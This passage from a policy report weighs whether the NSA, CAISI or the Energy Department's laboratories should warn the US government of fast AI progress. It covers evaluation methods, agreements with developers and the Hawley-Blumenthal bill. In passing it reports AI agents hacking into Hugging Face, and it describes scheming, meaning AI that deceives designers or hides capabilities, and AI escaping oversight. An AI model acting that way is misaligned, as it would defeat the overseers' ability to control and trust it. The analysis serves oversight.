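If the benchmark were public, adversaries could work out which kinds of attack the American government can and cannot detect. Hickok, a critic of the order, concedes this main benefit of secrecy in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026). Companies could also train their models on public questions, which would make the scores worthless for tracking progress.

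The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and the White House has said less about why the framework must be secret too. An official told Axios only that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." More broadly, the administration argues in the order that advanced AI creates security problems that agencies must handle together, while heavy regulation would slow American companies down. A voluntary scheme run by an agency that already keeps secrets fits that reasoning fairly well.

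The NSA also has kinds of experts that ODNI lacks. It has employed mathematicians and hackers for decades, and people who break into networks for a living should be good at judging whether a model can break into them. They would have to learn more about machine learning research to judge whether AI was automating that research, but they would start well ahead of most intelligence analysts.

Companies also have practical reasons to work with the NSA. It can tell a laboratory which foreign hackers are trying to steal its models, and NSPM-11 already has the AI Security Center helping companies protect their technology. Staff at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed the order as the start of institutions the government will need as AI advances, even though it covers only cybersecurity for now. On that view, the NSA could add tests of AI research and loss of control to its existing process.

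That would be reasonable for the tests, but the resources are uncertain. The order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it leaves unclear who should do the technical work on the benchmark and with what resources. The scheme also depends on a presidential order. In comments reported by TechCentral.ie, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project complained that the United States still has no predictable process in law for evaluating frontier models, so the next president could end this one as quickly as Trump ended Biden's.

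### Setting the test and marking it

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. Nobody outside has both the access and the expertise to catch a mistake. Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors to stand between the developers and the officials who decide.

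The assessors would be federally funded research and development centers, independent organizations that do long-term technical work for the government. Liu suggests four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure buildings, suitable staff and Pentagon contracts. Their government agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on funding from the companies whose models they would examine. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for government use. NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA.

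This would be a clear improvement, and the benchmark could stay classified. Liu accepts that it would take extra time and resources, which matters when a review lasts no more than 30 days. The assessors would also be more independent of AI companies than of the NSA, because the Pentagon would pay them and some already work closely with the agencies that run the benchmark. For warning, their greatest value might be continuity, since an assessor that tested every major model for five years would have a record of progress that could survive a change of director.

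Using outside assessors would not address the complaint that the public and most of Congress know too little. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs. Nolan reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill to give civilians oversight of frontier AI, has argued that the work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned." Secrecy is a smaller problem for a warning meant for the president than for a rule that companies must follow. But secrecy makes it harder to find out afterward whether the NSA missed something, and if nobody can check the center's work, it will be slow to learn from its errors.

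### An agency that uses the flaws it finds

The NSA defends American computers and also breaks into foreign ones, often through unfixed software flaws. For years it used a flaw in Microsoft Windows without telling the company. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals in Britain and businesses around the world.

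A model that can find thousands of such flaws is therefore both very useful to the NSA and a danger to its mission. If trusted partners used the model to repair their software, the NSA might lose some of its ways into foreign networks. That could give it a reason to keep the model in government hands for longer, or to play down the model's abilities so that others would not hurry to fix the flaws. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done either with an AI model, but its assessment would be easier to trust if someone without that interest had checked it.

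The government already uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which involves several agencies, to decide whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 has a section on reviewing AI security flaws through this process. That might help with individual flaws, but it would not settle who should judge an AI advance that affects the NSA's own work. The same problem arises with the advances in cryptography that prompted a joint statement from the NSA and two other offices in December 2026.

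Rudd would also be an awkward choice to deliver the warning. As NSA director, he answers to the defense secretary, works under the DNI on intelligence, and commands the military's cyber forces. The White House officials the director consults would learn that a model had passed the threshold, but the order doesn't require the director to estimate what will happen next or to tell the president which decisions cannot wait.

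## Could CAISI own it?

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, publishes the nearest thing the US government has to a public warning about AI progress. When a Chinese company releases an important model, CAISI tests it and often estimates how many months the model is behind the best American ones. It also tests unreleased American models if their makers agree. But CAISI gets only $10 million a year, has no permanent director, and has no duty to tell the president what its results mean.

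### Three names for much the same work

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. In May 2025 the Trump administration was about to rename it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the center's responsibilities were largely unchanged in an early draft of the press release. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would be called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which dropped "safety" from the name.

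Lutnick's version kept the center as industry's main contact in government and gave it several new duties. It would look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI, assess international competition, and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Its own testing would focus on "demonstrable risks," such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. The institute's earlier assignment under NSM-25 had also included system autonomy, the subject closest to both AGI and loss of control. The new list omits autonomy but doesn't forbid work on it.

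In autumn 2026 the center changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives nearly the same list of duties as in 2025, with "AI" changed to "SI."

### Ten million dollars and an acting director

CAISI's budget is about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. NIST's page on the center gives no staff numbers. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)* lists six technical teams as of April 2026, including ones for cyber, agent security, and chemistry and biology.

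The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said everyone had understood his appointment to be temporary (Jamie Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks but still hadn't by November.

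CAISI stretches its budget by using outside expertise. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon. CAISI chose the subject, and Scale built the test and ran it on about 30 frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The best models were right about 67% of the time. Scale offered to do the same in any other field the government cares about. This is a cheap way to get good tests, but a warning office would also need its own staff to interpret the results every month.

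### What the companies let it test

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with the institute in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST said those three agreements built on earlier partnerships that had been renegotiated to fit Lutnick's instructions and the White House's AI Action Plan.

The 2026 agreements let government evaluators test a model before and after its release. Some of this testing can take place in classified settings, with experts from other agencies. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Executive Gov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

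Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. This makes the results much more useful, because a public model may refuse to write an attack on a piece of software, and the tester then can't tell whether the model could have written it. In its summer 2026 tests, CAISI ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the companies' outer layer of safeguards switched off. Any tendency to refuse that came from training remained, so even these scores may somewhat understate what the models can do.

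NIST's public account of the agreements describes access to models, but no right for CAISI to watch a training run, see how a company uses a model internally, or learn how much of the company's research its AI agents now do. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before relied on this kind of information, from interviews and internal records. Under the agreements as NIST describes them, a company could comply fully without telling CAISI about such an acceleration.

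The agreements are also voluntary. Lutnick said in 2025 that the government would check models but that "we're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That promise probably partly explains why the companies cooperate. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

### How CAISI measures China's lag

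CAISI published its first study of a Chinese developer in September 2025, because the Action Plan had told it to assess adversaries' systems. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on nearly all of them, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models were less secure and were helping to drive a rapid rise in worldwide use of Chinese AI. Two months later, CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet, though still behind the leading American ones.

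By the time it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI had a way to convert scores into months. It borrowed the idea from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who have answered questions of different difficulty. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

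CAISI then scores models on a scale like the one used for chess players, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time. To find the lag, CAISI plots the scores against release dates and checks when American models reached the same level. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months, the time between their releases.

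DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only two months. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked about as good as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It did much worse on tests that developers could not easily have trained for, including PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, which is a good reason to prefer its estimate.

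The next model CAISI assessed at length was GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. Like DeepSeek V4, it is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. The table gives percentage scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacking flaws in browser software) | – | 21 | 41 | 57 |
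| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32 | 39 | 71 | 66 |
| PortBench (rewriting software tools) | 44 | 42 | 78 | 80 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 74 | 75 | 81 | 90 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74 | 75 | 79 | 83 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 90 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| SMT 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 96 | 98 | 99 | 95 |

Overall, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so it was about six months behind. On cyber tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, and was only about four months behind. Z.ai had placed its model's coding between Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench it scored well below even Opus 4.6.

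The shorter lag in cyber deserved a leader's attention because GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack, although it did refuse most openly malicious questions. Anyone running their own copy can also strip out its safeguards. Americans could therefore assume that from June 2026, attack skills that had been at the American frontier in February were available to anybody with enough computing power.

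### How good is the estimate?

Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI's counterpart, separately reached a similar answer. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber, down from a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The agreement matters because CAISI also has a duty to help American technology dominate international standards, so people could easily suspect it of rating Chinese models too low.

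The method still has weaknesses. The mathematics tests no longer separate the models, since GLM-5.2 scored higher than Mythos Preview on one of them. The formula also reduces each model to a single ability score, which hides differences between fields. A Chinese model could match the frontier in hacking but be a year behind in science, and its average would not show how strong it was at hacking. CAISI partly avoids this by estimating cyber ability separately.

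Test setup also affects the scores. CAISI ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and the scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. CAISI gives every model the same basic agent software and a fixed computation budget. This makes the comparison fair, but an intelligence analyst would care about what a model can do for a determined team that tunes everything to suit it, and CAISI's scores may understate that.

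None of the tests in the table measures whether a model can plan and carry out AI research, the ability that would matter most for a sudden acceleration. Most also share the NSA benchmark's bias toward answers a computer can check.

The American and Chinese trend lines compare only public models, which is their most serious limitation for warning. They leave out models that Anthropic or OpenAI uses only internally and any that DeepSeek or Z.ai has not released. If a Chinese laboratory built a far better model and kept it secret, CAISI's estimate would not change.

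### How fast does it report?

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17, a month after the model came out. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that Silicon Valley leaders had praised the model within days of its release for matching Opus 4.8 at agent work, and described general confusion over how to measure AI risk. Taking a month to produce a careful assessment is acceptable if Chinese models trail American ones by six months, but the assessment would be late if they had caught up.

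CAISI can be quicker. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, so defenders had a few days' notice of what the model could do. The assessment includes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious kind of break-in. The best American models did so in an average of 20 out of 41 cases.

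To move this quickly, the two institutes estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. This left a wide margin of error, which they acknowledged. It is reasonable for a warning to give a rough, clearly labeled judgement in time and a better one later.

GLM-5.3 was a harder test. When Z.ai announced the model on August 14, the company reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On CyberGym, which tests finding flaws rather than exploiting them, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026).

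CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21% on ExploitBench a month earlier. The two figures come from different testers and may not be strictly comparable. If they are roughly comparable, Z.ai more than doubled its score in two months and nearly matched Mythos Preview's. A warning office would have wanted to check that gain independently before Z.ai published the weights two weeks later. CAISI did assess GLM-5.3, but NIST announced the result after the weights were public.

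This work depends on Chinese companies continuing to release their models' weights. CAISI downloads the weights and runs them on its own cloud servers, where it controls the setup and nobody in China can see its questions. It could run only some of its tests on Kimi K3, whose weights were not yet out. If Chinese companies kept their best models closed, CAISI would know much less about them.

### Do intelligence analysts see the results?

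CAISI chairs TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group the institute set up in November 2024. Its founding members included the Pentagon's chief AI office, the NSA, the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

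TRAINS members develop tests together, attack models to find their weaknesses, and write joint assessments of risks to national security. Through TRAINS, a CAISI engineer can ask a nuclear expert whether a model's advice on nuclear materials is any good. The May agreements also let TRAINS experts help test the companies' models.

Some findings almost certainly reach the intelligence community this way, because the NSA is part of it. CAISI's duties also include coordinating with the intelligence agencies on evaluations. But most of the people who attend are there as testers, and the NSA's testers are not the analysts who write for the President's Daily Brief. NIST's description of TRAINS includes no duty to send results to the National Intelligence Council and no rule about which results are urgent. An alarming finding might reach the president in a day if the right person attended the meeting,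 or sit in a shared folder for a month.

CAISI could easily fix this by agreeing with ODNI on a short list of results that its staff must report within 24 hours, such as a model completing a week of AI research without help. The companies would have to accept this in their agreements, since some may have shared their models on the understanding that only testers would see the results.

### Good at measuring, new to warning

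The best reason to give CAISI the job is that it can tell whether a claimed advance is real. When DeepSeek's numbers implied a two-month lag, CAISI had private tests ready and could explain why it disagreed.

CAISI is also the only candidate that can study American and foreign AI with the same staff and tests, without the legal limits that stop an intelligence agency from examining Americans. Executive Gov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* reported that in December 2025 CAISI was recruiting people to monitor AI around the world and write reports on how American and foreign capabilities were changing. This work is close to monitoring a list of indicators.

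Publication is another advantage. Outside experts can check and challenge CAISI's arithmetic, and they can see afterward whether it was right. Nobody outside government can do this with the NSA's classified benchmark. But this advantage has weakened. The Associated Press reported on November 8 that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking why since August. Some work is still public. NIST's list of the center's recent work includes the GLM-5.3 assessment and draft guidance, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI adds to what a person can do alone. But the list has no assessment of a new American model since the center was called the AI Safety Institute, so CAISI's results for the companies that matter most to AGI are now about as secret as the NSA's.

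CAISI lacks experience judging intentions and consequences. Its reports assess how capable a model is, but they don't estimate what Z.ai will do next, how likely Beijing is to use a model for an attack, or which decisions the United States can no longer delay. CAISI has no spies, no intercepts and no analysts who have spent years studying Chinese officials. It could ask for classified reporting, but its staff would need clearances and secure offices to use much of it. A few dozen engineers could learn some of the necessary skills from experienced warning officers, but they would be beginners in a field where people with decades of practice have often failed.

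CAISI's testers might also require too much evidence before issuing a warning. A measurement laboratory earns its reputation by waiting until it is sure of a result before announcing it, but a warning officer often has to speak up when the probability of an event is only 60%, as Charles Allen did about Kuwait in July 1990.

### The distance to the president

A warning from CAISI would have to pass from its director to the director of NIST, then to the commerce secretary, and then to the White House. Raman currently holds the first two posts, which removes one step. The secretary sits in the cabinet and can reach the president easily, but could also decide that a warning was premature.

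The secretary has reasons to do so. The Commerce Department promotes American exports, and a report that a leading American company was losing control of its AI would hurt an industry the secretary is supposed to help. The center also depends on the secretary to exist, because no law establishes it. Lutnick could rename it, rewrite its duties and have its agreements renegotiated without asking Congress. One director lasted only a few days, so a successor who had seen that would know the job offers little protection.

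The department has also become harder for companies to trust since it used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026. A company deciding whether to give CAISI a model with its safeguards removed must now consider that another office in the same department could block its product.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think closer ties to the White House could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan experts to do this kind of work, and other critics worry that officials could soften or bury findings to please the industry.

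Both sides have a point, since the agency responsible for warning needs to be close to the president and hard for the president's staff to silence. An informal arrangement brings CAISI close to the president but doesn't protect it from being silenced. It leaves no record of what CAISI told the White House or when, so nobody could later establish whether CAISI had given a warning.

### What Congress might change

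H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish the center in law. A substitute text that the House Science Committee published in June 2026 would rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and double its budget to $20 million a year. The bill does not appear to have become law.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would come closer than any existing rule to giving CAISI a warning job. The director would have to assess AI development trends in the United States and adversary countries against "key artificial intelligence capabilities milestones" of the director's choosing. Those milestones could serve as a list of indicators. A yearly report to Congress would cover dangerous capabilities that AI has now and those it might plausibly gain in the next few years, so CAISI would have to forecast as well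 as measure.

The director would also have a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council without the secretary's approval. But because the text uses the word "may," a director could keep an alarming result within the department without breaking any rule.

The bill would let the center hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries as high as the vice president's. Leading AI companies pay far more, but that is high for a government salary and would help the center recruit. The center could run both classified and unclassified evaluations, which would make it easier to work with intelligence analysts.

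Access would remain voluntary. To encourage companies to share information, the bill would exempt what they provide from public records requests and bar federal, state and local governments from using it to regulate the activity it concerns. Engineers might speak more freely under that rule, but it could also hinder the government's response to an emergency. If a company told CAISI that it was struggling to control a model, and CAISI told the president, lawyers might argue that the government could not base an order to the company on that information. Congress could avoid the problem with an exception for emergencies.

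The bill would make the center more secure than it is now, but the whole section would expire five years after enactment. The commerce secretary would still appoint the director, through the head of NIST, and the bill sets no fixed term for the job.

A separate proposal would place an intelligence community counterintelligence office at the Commerce Department, which has no intelligence agency of its own. There is no public sign that the office has opened. Its job would be to protect secrets from foreign spies, and CAISI has secrets worth stealing, including private tests and versions of frontier models without their usual safeguards. The office would have no reason to assess AI progress, but its officers would have clearances and secure links to the intelligence agencies. CAISI's testers would at least have someone in their own department who knew how to get an urgent finding to an intelligence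 analyst.

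## Could the Energy Department's laboratories own it?

The Energy Department has both scientists and intelligence analysts, often at the same site. The National Intelligence Council's analysts have no laboratory, and CAISI has testers but no intelligence analysts. Sponsors of a 2024 U.S. Senate bill counted more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers at the department's 17 national laboratories. Many are cleared to see nuclear secrets, and the weapons laboratories run classified supercomputers to check that old warheads still work. But few of these people have trained a frontier model, and no law requires AI companies to show them one, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want to change.

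### Intelligence analysts at a weapons laboratory

The department's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence has its origins in the Second World War, when American officials wanted to know how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. The problem was much like warning of AI progress now, because it concerned a rival's secret technical work. Scientists and soldiers followed the advancing armies into Europe and learned from captured papers that Germany was far from building a bomb.

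Congress made the Energy Department's intelligence office part of the intelligence community in 1992. The office has 14 "field intelligence elements," groups of analysts based at the laboratories and other sites. They mostly study foreign nuclear programs, but the department's *About the Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence (IN)* also lists "strategic scientific and technological developments and trends" among their subjects. Foreign AI would fit under that heading, so they would not need a new law to study it.

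The best-known of these groups is the Z Program at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It began in 1965 as Z Division, under an agreement with the CIA, to study Soviet and Chinese nuclear tests. It has since expanded to cover chemical and biological weapons, terrorist groups and computer network security.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's recruitment notice, *Intelligence Analyst*, describes a job on a team that studies missiles, space systems and weapons of mass destruction. The team combines reporting from every kind of source, interprets imagery and translates Chinese technical documents. The analyst writes finished assessments to the intelligence community's standards and travels to present them to the agencies that sponsored the research. In an older description of its intelligence work, the laboratory said it aimed to "discover early indications" of weapons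 proliferation, which is close to the job of a warning office.

These analysts can also ask weapons designers at their own laboratory whether a foreign design would work. The department's experts were right about Iraq's aluminum tubes in 2002 because they understood centrifuges.

Some of the methods would carry over to AI. A reactor that makes weapons plutonium produces roughly one gram a day for each megawatt of heat, so an analyst who can estimate the heat can estimate the plutonium. If imagery suggested that a Chinese data center draws 100 megawatts, and each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, the site would hold about 67,000 chips. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second per chip, the site could do about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in three months, twice the threshold in Biden's 2023 reporting requirement.

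The president could learn from that estimate how big a training run the Chinese company could manage, but not how good the model would be. An analyst who counted only chips could have missed Anthropic's recent acceleration, which METR did not attribute to training compute.

### A year of testing Claude

The department's main public work on frontier models concerns nuclear weapons. In April 2024 Anthropic partnered with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous part of the department that maintains the nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment to see whether the models would reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge.

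The two then built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. The NNSA could not reveal classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level it could share. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and tested it on made-up conversations, and the NNSA checked the results.

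The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying conversations, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all the conversations correctly. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test conversations were worrying, whereas almost all real conversations are harmless. FedScoop reported that the test used a little over 300 prompts, so only about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations could easily flag none in a sample of 80.

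The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's real traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

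A warning office could learn most from how the NNSA turned secret knowledge into a list of signs that a private company could look for. The office could make a similar list for dangerous AI progress. But the project's classifier screens what users ask about nuclear weapons, so it would not detect if Claude began to do most of Anthropic's research. In its account of the project, Anthropic doesn't mention any NNSA access to information about that.

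The laboratories have looked at other dangers too. In 2024, Los Alamos began working with OpenAI on how to tell whether OpenAI's models help people do biological laboratory work. The department also takes part in TRAINS, the testing group that CAISI chairs.

### What the Genesis Mission adds

In November 2025, the White House announced the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Energy Department to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI among the partners, so the department has a formal relationship with most of the leading American developers. But these agreements are memorandums of understanding about joint research, and the announcement mentions no right to test the companies' unreleased models or see how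 the companies use them.

The projects show where the department's expertise lies. There were 297 by October 2026 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13, on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, 2026). In related work, the NNSA (2026) used AI to help design a test vehicle called Aires Tide and get it to flight testing faster and more cheaply.

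In all this work, scientists use AI to study other subjects. The department could still develop a good indicator by recording how long similar projects took with each new generation of models. This would provide independent evidence of how much AI was speeding up research, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic now publish such figures only about themselves. The evidence would come late, though, because the companies' own researchers can use a new model months before a physicist at Los Alamos can.

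### The bill that would make companies cooperate

Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. It would give the energy secretary 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The program would cover any AI system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and the law would apply to a company as soon as it took steps to start such a training run.

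Developers would have to take part and, if the secretary asked, hand over whatever the program needed, which could include a model's code, training data and weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves). They would also have to explain how they trained the model. A company that refused could not release the model and would be fined at least $1 million a day. A leading AI company might be able to pay that minimum of $365 million a year, but few could afford to stop releasing models.

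The bill only partly covers internal deployment. The ban applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody, so a company that refused to cooperate could keep using the model for its own research. It would still owe the daily fine, because the duty to supply information doesn't depend on release. A company might argue that a model it never sells is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce," as the bill's definition of a developer requires. Courts usually read that phrase broadly, but Congress could rule out the argument by naming internal use in the bill.

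The definition of loss of control is very broad, covering any case in which an AI system acts against its instructions, breaks its operators' rules, works beyond its intended scope or undermines attempts to shut it down. OpenAI's agents clearly met it when they broke into Hugging Face, but so would a chatbot that ignored a request to answer in one paragraph. The program would need a severity scale, like the Institute for Security and Technology's, to keep its staff from being overwhelmed by trivial cases.

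The bill has a separate category for "scheming," meaning that a system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do. Attempts count too, which helps with warning because a failed attempt may come well before a successful one.

The program would also have to help Congress judge whether AI could reach "artificial superintelligence." The bill defines this as AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks, works alone for long periods toward broad goals, and could potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. The department would propose ways to prevent or manage its development, including nationalization. These duties are closer to a duty to warn about AGI than anything the government has assigned so far.

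### What compulsory access would change

Under Executive Order 14409, officials might never see a model that a company kept for its own research. The bill would let the energy secretary ask for such a model as soon as the company had built it, and have NNSA testers run it on a classified computer. The secretary could probably also ask how much of the company's research the model was doing, because the department's report to Congress would have to analyze "automated AI development capabilities."

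But the secretary would have to know what to ask for, because the bill doesn't require a company to announce that it has started a training run, finished a model or lost control of one. A company could answer every request truthfully without mentioning the model that mattered most. Congress could fix this by adding a few lines that require regular reporting.

The size threshold could also miss a very capable system trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, particularly one that copied much of its ability from a larger system. The secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, and companies could develop several new models in that time.

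The reporting schedule could also make a warning arrive too late. The secretary would send Congress a plan for federal oversight within 360 days and update it at least once a year. The plan would describe trends in the test results, including any sign that models might escape human oversight. The bill sets no deadline for reporting an urgent finding and doesn't require the secretary to tell the president.

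The bill provides no new money either. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argues that the program would amount to regulation in practice, even though the department could not directly regulate the companies, and that it would certainly grow into active regulation. That prediction may be overconfident, since the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. But a company that expects testing to lead to licensing will send its lawyers to meet the testers, so officials may get the model's weights without the frank conversations that METR had at Anthropic.

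Forced disclosure would also put several companies' most valuable secrets in one department. President Clinton reorganized the department's intelligence work in 1998 because he feared that China had penetrated the weapons laboratories. The laboratories have long experience of guarding secrets, but these new ones would give foreign spies more reason to target them. Testing a model on the company's own computers, under supervision, would reduce the risk.

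### Little chance of passing this year

Senator Marsha Blackburn became a cosponsor of the bill in March 2026. She sits on the Commerce Committee, which has to consider it. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her support might be enough to get the bill a committee hearing, but that opposition from the AI industry could still stop it.

In September, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote, after current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees spoke publicly about existential risks from AI. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they said, citing the recent hacking by AI agents. But *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) also reported that President Trump had called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and that House Speaker Mike Johnson did not plan to act on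 AI before the November elections.

Hawley kept pushing for regulation at a hearing two weeks later, which put him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a competing draft from other Senate negotiators that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would override state AI laws, so a warning office might be unable to use the risk summaries that California now receives.

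There is no public sign that either chamber has voted on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If the bill has not passed by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Do nuclear scientists understand frontier models?

The laboratories understand parts of advanced AI systems very well, because they have decades of experience with large computers, numerical methods and machine learning for science. El Capitan, Livermore's classified supercomputer, has more than 44,000 processors. At 40% of their peak speed for AI arithmetic, they could do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a little over two months. Testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so the laboratories could run almost any model a company gave them.

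Training a frontier model also takes knowledge that researchers gain mostly by doing it, such as which data to use, how to reward a model for good work and what to do when a training run goes wrong. The companies keep much of this secret. Livermore uses El Capitan mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, and no Energy Department laboratory is known to have trained a general-purpose model that rivals those of the leading companies. A Livermore scientist could measure a model's knowledge of plutonium chemistry better than anyone at CAISI, but might not know whether a new training method was a minor improvement or the start of much faster progress.

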